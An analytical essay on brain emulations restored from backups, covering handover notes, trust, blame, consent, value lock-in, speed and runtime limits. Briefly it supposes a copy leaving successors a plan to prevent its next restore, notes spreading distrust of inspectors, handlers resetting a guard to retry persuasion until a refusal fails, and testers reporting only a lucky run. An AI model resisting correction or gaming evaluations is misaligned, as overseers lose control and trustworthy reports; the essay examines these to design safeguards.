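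Copies of one person should do better than Ought's volunteers. They would share a vocabulary and working habits, and could have a month instead of ten minutes. They could also practice writing notes before the project saved the state they all start from. But they would share blind spots, so 41 copies of one programmer might be even less likely to find the faulty line.

Reading would also take up more and more of the copies' time. Suppose that each copy works 200 hours a month and needs one hour to read about each previous month. In the last month of a ten-year project, the copy would spend 119 hours reading, or about 60% of its working time. Summaries would help, but each rewriting can lose or distort something. If every handover had a 99% chance of preserving a particular fact, the fact would have only about a 30% chance of surviving 119 handovers. The project should also keep the original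 records, so that a copy can check the summary when something looks wrong.

### What the notes should contain

A note that gives only instructions may fail when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it. If a chemist records only that a tank must stay below 40 degrees, the chemist's successor won't know whether the limit still applies after the laboratory replaces the tank.

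Explanations can mislead too. Goldhaber and Evans cite an experiment by Derex and colleagues in which people took turns trying to improve a wheel. Performance could improve from one person to the next even though people did not understand why. Passing on a theory could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. But *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* of technology mentions another study with the same setup in which understanding did help. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* found that passing on knowledge narrowed the options people explored. This saves time if the rejected options are bad, but if one was good, a whole series of copies may never try it. A careful note would therefore include the reason for a rule, how sure the writer is, and what nobody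 has tried.

Operators could also run the old and new copies together for a subjective day so one could teach the other. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that chains of people are more likely to build on earlier progress when they can use teaching or language. But a good teacher also passes on attitudes along with the facts.

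Notes can carry value drift in the same way. Suppose a guard returns to its starting state each month but keeps a journal. In the third month, it writes that the inspectors are careless. The next copy reads this, watches for carelessness, finds some and adds that the inspectors don't deserve much cooperation. After several years, each new guard may turn against the inspectors within an hour of starting work, although its saved state has not changed. A paranoid chemist could do the same damage in one message by warning its successor that the operators are dead. The successor would have good reason to believe the warning, because it is written in the successor's own style and comes from someone it trusts completely. A copy that did not want to be erased could also leave its successors a plan to prevent the next restore.

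The project could limit the notes to results, reasons and next steps, and have outsiders read them. For his treaty inspectors, Shulman suggests that messages be public and short enough to prevent hidden codes. Such limits would suit a guard better than a researcher, whose most useful notes may be long and full of hunches. They also can't exclude all opinion, since a writer can influence a reader by choosing which facts to report.

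But an emulation needs some outside influence to keep its knowledge current. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* notes that an emulation would have to keep studying its original to maintain a perfect understanding of her goals. Similarly, if a guard is repeatedly restored to the same state for decades, the laws and wishes of the public it protects will change while its knowledge of them does not.

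Operators could test how the notes affect an emulation by starting several pairs of copies from the same saved state and giving the notes to only one copy in each pair. If the copies that read the notes were consistently more suspicious of the inspectors than the others, the notes would be the cause. The operators would still have to find out whether the inspectors had been careless.

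## Whether a restored emulation can still be trusted

A bank may trust a cashier because she has handled money honestly in every situation it has seen. It may also trust her because she remembers her promises, learns from her mistakes and will be there to answer for them. These two reasons for trust usually occur together in human employees, but restoring an emulation strengthens the first and weakens the second.

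Operators who restore an emulated guard to the same saved state every month know how that state has behaved before, and each month is another test of it. If the guard has served 120 such months without an incident and conditions stay much the same, its operators can be 95% confident that the chance of an incident next month is below about 2.5%. Ten years without an incident would be weaker evidence of this kind for a guard that was never restored, because it would begin its 121st month in a state its operators had never tested.

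An emulation that works as a guard and has been restored to an earlier state cannot keep a promise it made last month unless somebody tells it about the promise. If it made a mistake in March, it will probably make the same mistake in April under the same conditions. A colleague who wants to know what it was thinking in March cannot find out by asking it.

### Blame and apology

Suppose the guard lets an unauthorized visitor into the laboratory on June 20, and its operators then restore it to its June 1 state. The restored guard's mind contains no trace of the visitor or of the decision to let them in.

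Courts generally hold people responsible for crimes they cannot remember, such as assaults they committed while drunk. But those people did commit the crimes. The restored guard's mind dates from 19 days before the visit, so punishing it is closer to punishing someone for what they would have done.

Whether the guard is guilty is a separate question from whether it is dangerous. A human guard who opened the door, felt ashamed and changed her habits would be guilty but safer than before. The restored guard may be innocent, but it is exactly as likely to open the door as it was on June 1.

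Blame also deters people, but less so if they expect to be restored. A guard that expects to be restored at midnight has little reason to fear a reprimand tomorrow. It is also harder to bribe with money, since it won't remember being paid, though someone could still offer to help a person or cause it cares about.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked which copies should be punished for a crime that one of them commits. He later answered in *The Age of Em* that the whole clan, all the copies of one person, would be liable. Clan liability works even if no copy remembers the crime, and it gives the copies a reason to watch each other. It seems fair for compensation, which companies already pay for the acts of former employees, but much less fair for imprisonment.

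Hanson also expects archived copies to help courts establish what someone knew and intended. If the operators save the guard's state on June 20 before restoring it, an investigator can start a copy and ask why it opened the door. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that copies would be obvious witnesses in a trial because of what they know about each other. He also asked whether all copies are guilty of something their original did before the copying. Blame is easier to justify for copies made after the deed, because they all remember it.

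A restored guard can still apologize the way a president apologizes for what an earlier government did, by acknowledging the harm and offering to make up for it. But it cannot show remorse for a choice it doesn't remember making.

### Persuasion that handlers can repeat

Most people become wary after someone has tried several times to talk them into something. An emulation's handlers can prevent this by restoring it to an earlier state after each attempt. For example, if an emulation guarding a store of dangerous material refuses to open it, the handlers can restore the emulation and try a different argument, and it will not remember the first.

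Suppose each new argument has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one of n arguments works is:

1 − 0.99^n

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. If each attempt takes an hour at human speed, 459 attempts take between 11 and 12 weeks of full-time work. If the handler is also an emulation and both run at 1,000 times human speed, the same attempts take less than half an hour.

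If the software has no random element, an emulation started from the same state and given the same input will always respond the same way. If an argument fails, the handlers therefore have to try a different one, but an argument that works once will work on every copy they start from that state.

The company in Bradley and Saad's thought experiment treats Emma in a similar way, in the name of safety. It secretly places her in situations that tempt her to act against humanity, and sometimes makes her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also erases her memory when she behaves well, so that she cannot form plans against it.

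Repeated tests show how often an emulation fails, provided the testers report every result. An emulation with an even chance of failing each of ten tests will pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. A company that repeated the ten tests until this happened, and reported only that attempt, could make the emulation look very reliable.

Restoring an emulation can also prevent it from reporting abuse. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that someone could torture an uploaded mind without leaving physical evidence. If the torturer then restores the mind to a state saved before the torture, it won't remember what happened.

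Hanson thinks emulations in unusual situations will suspect they are in a simulation, and that this suspicion will make them especially loyal. A guard might refuse to open the store because the request looks like a test. But a handler could exploit the same suspicion by convincing the guard that the store isn't real.

### Consent from an earlier self

Before the scan, a template might agree that operators may restore any copy that becomes ill. Some psychiatric patients similarly use an advance directive to ask doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they object at the time. Treating them anyway is reasonable when the objection is a symptom of the illness.

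Restoring an emulation is less reasonable when it is well. After ten years of work, it may have friends and projects that the template knew nothing about and may not want to lose them. If it refuses, its operators can restore it from a copy saved when it still agreed. They could then get a new agreement every month, but these agreements would mean very little.

Bradley and Saad suggest that Emma's makers might eventually shape her mind so that she would accept constant surveillance if told about it. But her consent would not excuse them if she would give it only because they had deceived and brainwashed her.

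Refusals are useful information if someone records them. Suppose that at the end of 90 months out of 100, the guard asks its operators not to restore it. The guard that agrees at the start of each month evidently doesn't know how it will feel by the end. Before asking for its agreement again, the operators should tell it how often it has changed its mind.

### Values that cannot correct themselves

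People sometimes need years to discover that they were wrong about something important. A guard that returns to its starting state each month has only a month to notice a mistake in its values, and then forgets what it noticed. If the template believed that emulated animals could not suffer, someone would have to persuade the guard otherwise every month.

Emma's makers deliberately prevent this kind of correction. They give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values, and when she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, they delete the belief.

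For many jobs, fixed values are not a serious problem. Few people want an emulated guard to develop its own views about who may enter a laboratory. Managers, judges and legislators can change the rules, and they can replace the guard's saved state if they find that its values are out of date. The problem becomes serious when these people are themselves restored emulations, or depend on whoever controls the backups.

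### A forgotten evening or a partial death

Shulman, Hanson and Sandberg all suggest that an emulation may lose less by being restored than it seems to. Shulman's comparison with a forgotten evening is meant for people who think survival depends on psychological similarity. He credits the idea to Hanson, who expects emulations to regard a short-task copy that ends as "a part of them they choose not to remember."

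Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. But if an emulation dies in an accident and its operators restore it from a backup, it loses only the memories formed since the backup. He calls this a partial death, which does not seem as bad.

How good these comparisons are depends on how much the emulation loses. The philosopher Derek Parfit's account of survival helps to describe this loss. He argued that what matters is Relation R, "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause," rather than identity.

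Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections." Examples include remembering yesterday's breakfast, carrying out an intention formed yesterday, and still having the same belief or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit counted it as strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

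Psychological continuity is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness." A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing about being eight, so she is only weakly connected to the child she was. But on each day of her life she was strongly connected to herself the day before, and this chain reaches back to the child, so she and the child are psychologically continuous.

Suppose operators back up a guard on June 1, let it work until June 30 and then restore the backup. The restored guard is strongly connected to the guard of June 1, since it resumes in the middle of the same thought. The guard of June 30 is also continuous with the guard of June 1, through a chain of daily connections. But no such chain leads from the guard of June 30 to the restored guard, which has no memories of June and will not carry out intentions formed that month. The restored guard and the guard of June 30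 still resemble each other closely, because both inherited their character and older memories from the guard of June 1.

Parfit described a human case of this. Some sleeping pills leave people awake for a while but stop them from remembering the last half hour before they fall asleep. During that half hour, Parfit said, he would be continuous with his past self but not with the person who woke up in his bed the next day.

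A forgotten evening is therefore a good comparison when a guard loses an hour or a day, but not when it loses 20 years of friendships, skills and changes of mind. Sandberg's "partial death" fits both cases better, because a partial death can involve losing a little or a lot.

Neither comparison gives much reason to trust a restored emulation. Someone who forgets an evening also forgets any promises they made during it, but the people who heard those promises will still expect them to be kept.

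### What philosophers think about copying and uploading

Parfit's phrase "the right cause" can be interpreted in different ways. Parfit thought that any cause might do. People who insist on the normal cause, the continued existence of the same brain, would not accept a copy loaded from storage.

Two surveys asked philosophers about similar cases. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take the survey reported in *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (2013), and 931 took part. Shulman cites this survey, which asked about a teletransporter, a machine that rebuilds people elsewhere. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the question in 2020 with 1,785 philosophers from a wider range of departments, and added one about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation.

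| Question and group | Person survives | Person dies | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, all who answered | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Uploading, 2020, all who answered | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, warn against comparing the 2009 results with the full 2020 results. That comparison would suggest that the share of philosophers who think a teletransporter kills its user rose by nine percentage points, but in comparable departments it rose by only three. The full 2020 survey covered a different, wider population, and its main results left out people who skipped the question.

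The two questions from 2020 are safer to compare. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,575 philosophers answered the teletransporter question and 1,016 answered the uploading question. Answering "survival" to one correlated at 0.65 with answering "survival" to the other. Many of those who think a person survives the teletransporter but not uploading presumably believe a person can continue in a new body but not as software.

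Neither question is about restoring an emulation. An emulation is already software, so restoring it doesn't move its mind to a different kind of material. In that respect, restoration is more like teletransportation, except that the teletransported traveler keeps every memory. The answers also call for some caution. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* notes that many philosophers have come to distrust such thought experiments, partly because people seem to judge them inconsistently.

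Other theories of identity are hard to apply to emulations. The University of Southampton's *Personal Identity* describes animalism, the view that people are fundamentally organisms and could continue to exist without any psychological states. For an animalist, an emulation is not the person whose brain was scanned. But because an emulation is not an organism, animalism does not settle whether it survives being restored.

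### Which disputes depend on a theory of identity

We have to decide what counts as survival before we can say whether restoration harms the version of the guard that ends, or whether the restored guard deserves punishment for what happened on June 20. People who disagree about personal identity may never agree on these questions.

People who disagree about whether a restored guard is the same person can still agree on how likely it is to open the door next month, and on how many attempts a handler would need to persuade it. Cold Takes answers "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much" when discussing whether a digital copy of a person would be that person, on the grounds that the effects on the world would be the same. This is right about most dangers, but it is less helpful to a court that has to decide whom to punish.

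A laboratory could honor a guard's promises after a restoration, even though it is debatable whether the restored guard is the one that made them. It could attach promises to the job and give each new or restored guard a list of those still in force, just as companies routinely honor contracts that none of their current staff signed. Sandberg expects that contract law will need changes to deal with a party that has been copied.

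The emulation's beliefs about identity also matter, whether or not they are true. A guard that thinks being restored means dying has a strong reason to hide signs of illness. If it thinks restoration only means losing a few hours of memory, it has less reason to resist, but it may also care less about what it does in the last few hours before it. Operators can find out which belief a guard holds without deciding which is correct.

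### Fixing the loyalties of an army or a government

Restoring emulations could keep soldiers obedient, just as it keeps a guard trustworthy. Salamon and Shulman noted that an emulation could "reboot from disk" if it came to feel different, and that "Big Brother" could do this to keep its goals fixed.

Shulman imagines armies, bureaucracies and police forces staffed with short-lived copies. These could have billions of members who all share one ideology, perhaps enough to assign a member to every resident. Such a force could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal democratic constitution, but it could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

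Rulers have always depended on people who could decide to stop obeying them. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If emulated soldiers refused an order, restoring them to an earlier saved state would erase their memory of why they refused. Their commanders could also test the order on copies beforehand and choose a saved state that obeyed it.

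*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers how long an institution could preserve its values with methods like these. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely. It assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and its argument covers both designed AI systems and brain emulations.

An institution would store minds that hold its original values. Digital error correction and copies in many places could preserve them for millions of years. When an important or unfamiliar question arose, the institution would start a stored mind and tell it only what it needed to know. Because the choice of facts could influence the answer, the institution could start several copies, brief each one differently and have them discuss the question.

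The institution would often reset workers that did routine work. A job that needed years of experience would go to a long-running mind, and fresher minds would supervise it. They might not understand everything it did, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic.

Majority votes among copies of an emulation would correct most errors caused by random drift. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, the majority would be wrong only about once in 1,100 decisions. But voting would not correct a mistake that all nine shared.

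Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution could probably eliminate almost all internal drift if it wanted to. They also conclude that it could last for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue only that this is possible, and say little about whether anyone would want to do it.

They also point out that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run, but that an inflexible institution with badly chosen values could be an existential risk. If new ideas made experienced minds disagree with fresh minds, a very cautious institution could keep its members away from those ideas or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy altogether. A manager can replace a single guard who has mistaken values, but a world government with the same values might never let anyone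 discover the mistake.

Hanson thinks emulation would make strong central rulers more feasible, partly because rulers could fill positions of high trust with copies of themselves made for short tasks. But in a post on Overcoming Bias, he predicts that societies of emulations will be wary of clans whose copies cooperate too closely, since such clans could make organizations less flexible.

A uniform army would have military weaknesses too. An enemy that captured one soldier could practice on it until some trick worked, then use the trick on all the others. The soldiers would also forget the lessons of each campaign. But these weaknesses matter mainly while the army has rivals, and would do little to help residents of a country whose government had already won.

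A company that learned to produce reliable guards would therefore have much of what a dictator needs. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's makers prepare special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes. Laws could reduce the danger by limiting the share of restored copies in any army or police force, so that no government could stay in power with their support alone. Governments would have to pass such laws before they came to rely on the copies.

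### Keeping some continuity

One compromise is to run a single emulation without ever resetting it and have it supervise copies that start from a tested state and do short tasks. The copies would handle the dangerous material, while the supervisor would remember promises and learn from mistakes. If a copy did something wrong, the supervisor could explain why it had assigned that copy, apologize and change the instructions. But this moves the risk of breakdown and drift to the supervisor, which has more power than any of the copies.

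Fresh copies could check the supervisor in turn, much as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes. Suppose that after 15 years the supervisor wants to relax the rules on visitors, and a fresh copy objects. The supervisor may have learned something, or its values may have drifted. To find out which, the operators could have a different person present the supervisor's evidence to each of several fresh copies. If most of them agreed with the supervisor, its reasons would probably be good. If copies agreed only after months with the supervisor, drift would be more likely.

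Records could make up for some of what a restored emulation forgets. Hanson expects emulations to keep audio and video recordings of their lives, and to want reliable records of when they were copied. A guard would need to know at least what it had promised, what harm it had done and which requests it had refused. Reading the record would not bring back the guard's reasons or remorse, but it could help the guard keep its promises and recognize a handler who was repeating a refused request. Someone else should keep the record, because a guard's own notes can pass value drift on to its restored copy. Operators restore some emulations, such as treaty inspectors, to make them forget secrets. Those emulations' records would have to leave the secrets out.

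Limits on retries would protect a guard from repeated persuasion. If each argument has a 1% chance of working, a handler who gets only five attempts has about a 5% chance of success. Testers need many more attempts to find weaknesses, so they should be separate from the handlers and should not tell them which arguments worked. These limits are hard to enforce, because anyone with a private copy of the backup could practice on it in secret, then use an argument that they already knew would work. A project might therefore encrypt its backups and divide the key between two organizations, so that neither could start a copy alone.

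Outside witnesses could help enforce all these rules, because they would remember what the restored emulation had forgotten. In Shulman's plan for treaty inspections, each team includes copies from every government involved. The team runs inside a program whose code anyone can examine, and each member has its own way of alerting the world. A laboratory's operator, a court and a public body could each choose one member of a similar team for the laboratory.

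Hanson describes a "safe" that might prevent witnesses from leaking the secrets they learn. Two parties each put in a copy made for a short task, the copies share what they know, and only a single yes or no comes out. Inside the safe, an inspector's copy could study the full record of a restore and report only whether the operators had a good reason for it. The public would not learn the reason, and would still have to trust whoever built the safe.

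## Slowing down to rejoin human society

Most outside witnesses to an emulation's conduct would be humans, who live at human speed. At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation that writes to one of them and gets a reply the next day has waited nearly three subjective years and may have forgotten why it wrote. A supervisor who leaves work at five on Friday and returns at nine on Monday has also missed more than seven years of the emulation's life. *The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018), a paper on simulated societies that run faster than the outside world, warns that even a moderate speedup would make events inside them hard to track.

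Operators could limit an emulation's speed permanently, slow it to human speed from time to time, pause it while it waits, or connect it to human society through a chain of people who run at speeds in between.

### A permanent speed limit

At five times human speed, a next-day reply takes five subjective days, about as long as a letter takes to arrive. An emulation could follow the news and keep up friendships by mail, but it couldn't hold an ordinary conversation, because a five-second sentence would seem to last 25 seconds. It would seldom wait long enough to decide, like the paranoid chemist, that its operators were dead. A guard would hear about changes in the public's wishes while they still mattered. At 10,000 times human speed, a next-day reply would take 27 subjective years. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* mentions an emulation that runs that much faster than everything else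 until it goes insane, and assumes that competent operators would avoid this.

A speed limit would only postpone rigidity. A programmer who becomes rigid after 200 subjective years would still become rigid, but after 40 calendar years instead of ten weeks.

The limit would also give everyone else time to adjust. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived while processors were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. A legal limit might have a similar effect on faster hardware. But Eckersley and Sandberg also expect emulation to be more destabilizing if computing time is easy to steal, and a thief would have no reason to obey a speed limit. A country in a race might not obey it either, since Spigler expects whoever first builds a capable accelerated society to gain a clear advantage, even at moderate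 speeds.

Slowing down reduces lead time. At five times human speed, the 4,000 subjective years in Salamon and Shulman's example shrink to 20. How much this matters depends on the work. Spigler notes that a simulated society would still depend on the outside world for experimental data, maintenance and manufacturing, which may limit how fast it can usefully run. This limit would affect mathematics and philosophy less. In 1994, Hanson expected the first emulations to gain little from running much faster than their human co-workers, because people learn most jobs by watching and working with others.

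According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can take part in human society. Such a right would be more flexible than a limit on speed, because an emulation could give it up during working hours and claim it in the evenings.

### Slowing down from time to time

Evenings at human speed, a form of resynchronization, turn out to be very expensive. Suppose an emulation spends a share s of its subjective time at human speed and the rest at speed factor k. In each subjective year, the slow part takes s calendar years and the fast part takes (1 − s)/k. Its overall speed factor is therefore:

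1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If k is 1,000 and the emulation spends one subjective hour in 24 with humans, its overall speed factor is only about 23. The hour with humans takes an hour of real time and the other 23 take 83 seconds, so the emulation runs at human speed for 98% of real time.

| Subjective time at human speed | Overall speed factor | Subjective years in a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 4,000 |
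| 0.1% (10 minutes a week) | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1% (100 minutes a week) | 91 | 364 |
| 1 hour in 24 | 23 | 94 |
| 8 hours in 24 | 3 | 12 |

Even ten minutes a week halves the lead, and an hour a day removes almost all of it. Faster hardware barely helps, because the overall speed factor can never exceed 1/s, which is 24 for an hour a day. At that rate, raising k from 100 to 1,000 increases the overall factor by only about a fifth, from 19.5 to 23.5. Computer engineers know the same relationship as Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a program they can't speed up limits how much faster the whole program can run.

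Human contact reduces an emulation's overall speed much less if operators schedule it by calendar time rather than by the emulation's subjective time. An emulation that normally runs at 1,000 times human speed would still average 958 times if it slowed down to spend one hour with humans every calendar day. But it would live for more than two and a half years between conversations, so it would hardly remember a talk that its human friend remembered in detail from the day before.

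A project could keep more of its lead by having its emulations work in shifts. If each spent one subjective hour in 24 at human speed, 45 of them could keep one post staffed at full speed, with one working while the other 44 spent time with humans. If cost is proportional to speed, those 44 would add only about 4% to the cost of running the one at work. But AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that a slow emulation needs about as much memory as a fast one, so the project would also have to pay for 45 emulations' worth.

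The greater difficulty is that while one emulation spends an hour with humans, its colleagues live through 1,000 hours. It would return from every break to find the project six weeks further along. Guards might manage, since they need to know only a little about earlier shifts, but a researcher could spend most of each day catching up.

Regular conversation with humans would help the chemist and might slow the guard's value drift, but it would do little for the programmer. Restoring the emulation to an earlier backup afterward would erase whatever it had learned from the people it met.

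### Pausing while waiting

Operators can also stop an emulation when it asks a question and restart it when the answer arrives, so that the reply seems instant to the emulation. But if the answer takes a calendar day, the project loses the nearly three subjective years of work that the emulation could have done in that time.

Suppose an emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 works for an average of 30 subjective days, or 43 calendar minutes, before it needs an answer from a human, and is paused until the answer arrives. If the answer takes a calendar day, the overall speed factor is only 29. If it takes an hour, the overall factor is 419. Doubling the emulation's speed would make almost no difference in the first case, so a project that relied on pausing should spend its money on having people available around the clock.

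Pausing suits work that depends on slow experiments. Spigler suggests alternating between accelerated work in the simulation and tests in the outside world, using the results of each round in the next. If a laboratory test takes a month, a paused researcher doesn't experience the wait, but the delay still reduces the project's lead.

Pausing would have spared the chemist years of lonely waiting. It would also help the programmer a little, because idle time would not use up its adaptable years. It does less for the guard, because a pause provides no human company. If the guard's fast-running friends keep running during a one-day pause, they will be nearly three years older when it wakes, so operators would have to pause the whole group. A paused emulation also can't notice or object to anything that happens during the pause.

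### Intermediaries at graded speeds

Hanson expects emulations to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below. His talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) used steps of 16 for illustration. In it, he explained that emulations would want to match the speeds of the people they socialize and work with.

If each speed were eight times the one below it, the speed factors would be 1, 8, 64 and 512. Suppose a colleague at any speed takes one of their own days to answer a question. An emulation running at 512 would wait eight subjective days for an answer from someone at 64, 64 days from someone at 8, and 512 days from a human. If people at 64 could answer 90% of its questions, and people at 8 could answer 90% of the rest, only 1% would need a human, and its average wait would be 18 subjective days. One intermediary at 64 and one at 8 would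 together need 14% as much computation as the fast emulation, and they could serve many others too.

Emulations that normally lived among humans could also act as intermediaries, speeding up temporarily to visit a fast team and keep it company, as employees in Hanson's talk do to meet a faster boss. At a speed factor of 1,000, a subjective week takes ten calendar minutes, so a visitor could spend a week with the team and be away from human friends for only ten minutes. The team would lose no lead time. To receive one visitor every subjective month, it would need 33 visits per calendar day. If each visitor came once a calendar week, and so aged at twice the normal rate, about 230 visitors would be enough.

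Visits look like the most promising remedy for value drift, because they bring in people who still live in human society without slowing the work. But the visitors might have little influence. Hanson expects faster emulations to be richer, hold the senior jobs and win arguments, so that speed becomes a kind of social class. People often copy those they look up to, so visitors might take the team's values home instead of changing them.

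A chain of intermediaries has a similar weakness. If values differed slightly at each step, everyone in the chain might find their neighbors reasonable even though the humans at one end and the fastest emulations at the other had very different values. Intermediaries could also choose what each side heard. Humans would therefore need to question the fastest emulations directly occasionally, and accept the loss of speed.

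### Whether contact preserves values

People's values seem to follow the society they live in. Rudnev (2014) used survey data on people who had moved between European countries and found that their values were more closely related to those of the country they lived in than to those of the country they were born in. Some may have chosen countries that already suited them. But if the people around an emulation shape its values in proportion to the time it spends with them, brief contact with humans won't do much. An emulation that spends 1% of its subjective time with humans gives up 91% of its speed and still spends 99% of its life in other company.

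A few lasting friendships with humans might help an emulated guard more than many hours among strangers. Duwe and Clark (2013) followed 16,420 people released from prisons in Minnesota. After adjustment for other differences, those who had received at least one visit in prison had a 13% lower risk of being convicted of a new felony than those who had received none. Prisoners with loyal families might have done better even without visits, and avoiding conviction is only a rough sign of a person's values.

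Returning after a long separation can be hard in itself. Adler (1981) studied 200 employees who had come back to Canada after an average of two years abroad, and found that coming home was somewhat harder than leaving. Sussman (2002) surveyed 113 American teachers who had worked in Japan. Those who felt less American or more Japanese afterward tended to be more distressed on their return. Liem and Kunst (2013) interviewed 25 people who had served an average of 19 years of a life sentence. Many distrusted others, struggled to make decisions and felt they no longer belonged in the outside world.

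These groups were small, apart from the Minnesota one, and prison does more to people than separate them from society. But every two and a half subjective years, an emulation that met humans for an hour each calendar day would face a return like that of Adler's employees. It would find that it had changed while almost nothing at home had. If the meetings were awkward, it might start to avoid them.

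Isolation can also leave a person's values intact but their beliefs out of date. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974, almost 29 years after Japan surrendered. Search parties left newspapers and letters from his family, but he took them for enemy tricks. By most accounts, he and his companions killed about 30 islanders. He gave up only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of duty. Onoda's loyalty had hardly changed, but he was badly wrong about what it required. An emulated guard might make the same mistake, so some of its contact should be with people it knew before the scan.

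Contact with a changing society also changes a person. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A guard in close contact with Americans over those years would probably have changed its mind too. Contact can at best keep an emulation's values close to those of living people. The public would want that from a guard that serves it, but contact would be less useful to someone who wanted the guard to keep its original values.

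### A fast society of its own

A large community of emulations might not need human society. *Replication Ethics* (2017) answers the objection that an isolated emulated life would be miserable by proposing a simulated environment in which the emulation seems to deal with many other people. For anyone who sees no value in a life based on that deception, it proposes a large community of emulations that interact with one another, over many generations if desired. The copied teams in Hanson's talk have a hundred or a thousand members, enough for people to find friends and lovers among them. A fast community's surroundings might also be unusually stable. Even if the outside economy doubled every month, people living at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 83 years between doublings.

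This is a persuasive answer to the problem of breakdown. For most of history, people lived in small communities with few outside contacts, and most stayed sane. Some people prefer to live this way. In 1961, a volcanic eruption forced about 260 people to leave Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, for England. The next year they voted 148 to 5 to go home, and most did.

Companionship within the community protects less against value drift, because everyone can drift together. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) predicts that a virtual society might resemble the real one at first but would then develop its own inventions, fashions, interests and art. If its computers kept accelerating, the outside world would seem to slow down and eventually stop. Members of such a society would not seem strange to one another, and they would probably approve of the changes.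 A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations* suspects that people endorse changes in their values mainly because they judge the changes by their new values. The commenter can imagine being horrified by their own future self after hundreds of years of drift.

Small isolated groups quickly begin to change together, at least in minor ways. Harrington and colleagues (2019) recorded the speech of 11 people before and during a winter at an Antarctic station and found slight shared changes in how they pronounced some vowels. A change in accent is harmless, and a few months is too short to show much about whether values change too.

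Pitcairn, a Pacific island, is a much more serious case. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with a group of Polynesians, and the population has rarely exceeded 200. In 2004, a court convicted six of the seven men on trial there of sexual offenses, many against young girls and some committed decades earlier. Before the trial, several island women told reporters that sex at 12 or 13 was normal on Pitcairn. Isolation does not fully explain the abuse, since abuse also happens in places with plenty of outside contact. But the abuse on Pitcairn had gone on for decades despite visits from ships, and the investigation began only after a girl confided in a British police officer staying on the island. Someone who talks only briefly with a fast community might similarly miss what they would learn by living there.

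A larger community would be less vulnerable to the influence of one or two people, but size doesn't prevent change. The United States had more than 170 million people in 1958, and its views on marriage reversed within 63 years, which most people now consider a great improvement. A community running at 1,000 times human speed could change as much, for better or worse, in 23 calendar days, before most people outside knew the issue was being discussed.

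A community might also decide, like the people of Tristan da Cunha, that it would rather stay separate. That would be a reasonable choice for a community of novelists, but guards at a dangerous laboratory couldn't have the same freedom, because the people they protect would still be outside the community.

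## How long an emulation should be allowed to run

None of these arrangements limits how much subjective time one emulation lives through. After about four weeks at 1,000 times human speed, an emulation of a 45-year-old would be mentally older than any human in history.

The main reason to cap an emulation's runtime is that nobody has observed a human mind for much more than a century. An older mind might stay well, break down or become unbearably bored. A cap keeps emulations within the span for which there is some evidence.

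The cap should count every year that the mind has experienced, including the template's life before the scan. A copy started from a backup made 20 years into a career has already used those 20 years. Restoring an emulation to an earlier state returns its count to what it was at that point.

### Hanson's argument that minds become inflexible

Hanson gives a more specific reason to expect trouble in emulations that run for a long time. He argues in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* that as systems adapt to one setting, they tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. His examples include brains, software, product designs and species. Overcoming Bias' *More Than Death, Fear Decay* adds firms, empires, legal systems and machine learning systems. Once trained on one subject, machine learning systems are usually harder to train on a very different one.

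His explanation distinguishes content from architecture. Content is whatever people can easily change without changing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. The more content a system has built on its architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. An emulated programmer might learn a new command in an afternoon, but its basic way of dividing up a problem would be harder to change because thousands of other habits depend on it.

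Hanson expects most working emulations to be near their peak productivity, at a subjective age of 50 or more. He guesses that within a few subjective centuries they could no longer compete with younger ones.

### Whether software and organizations support him

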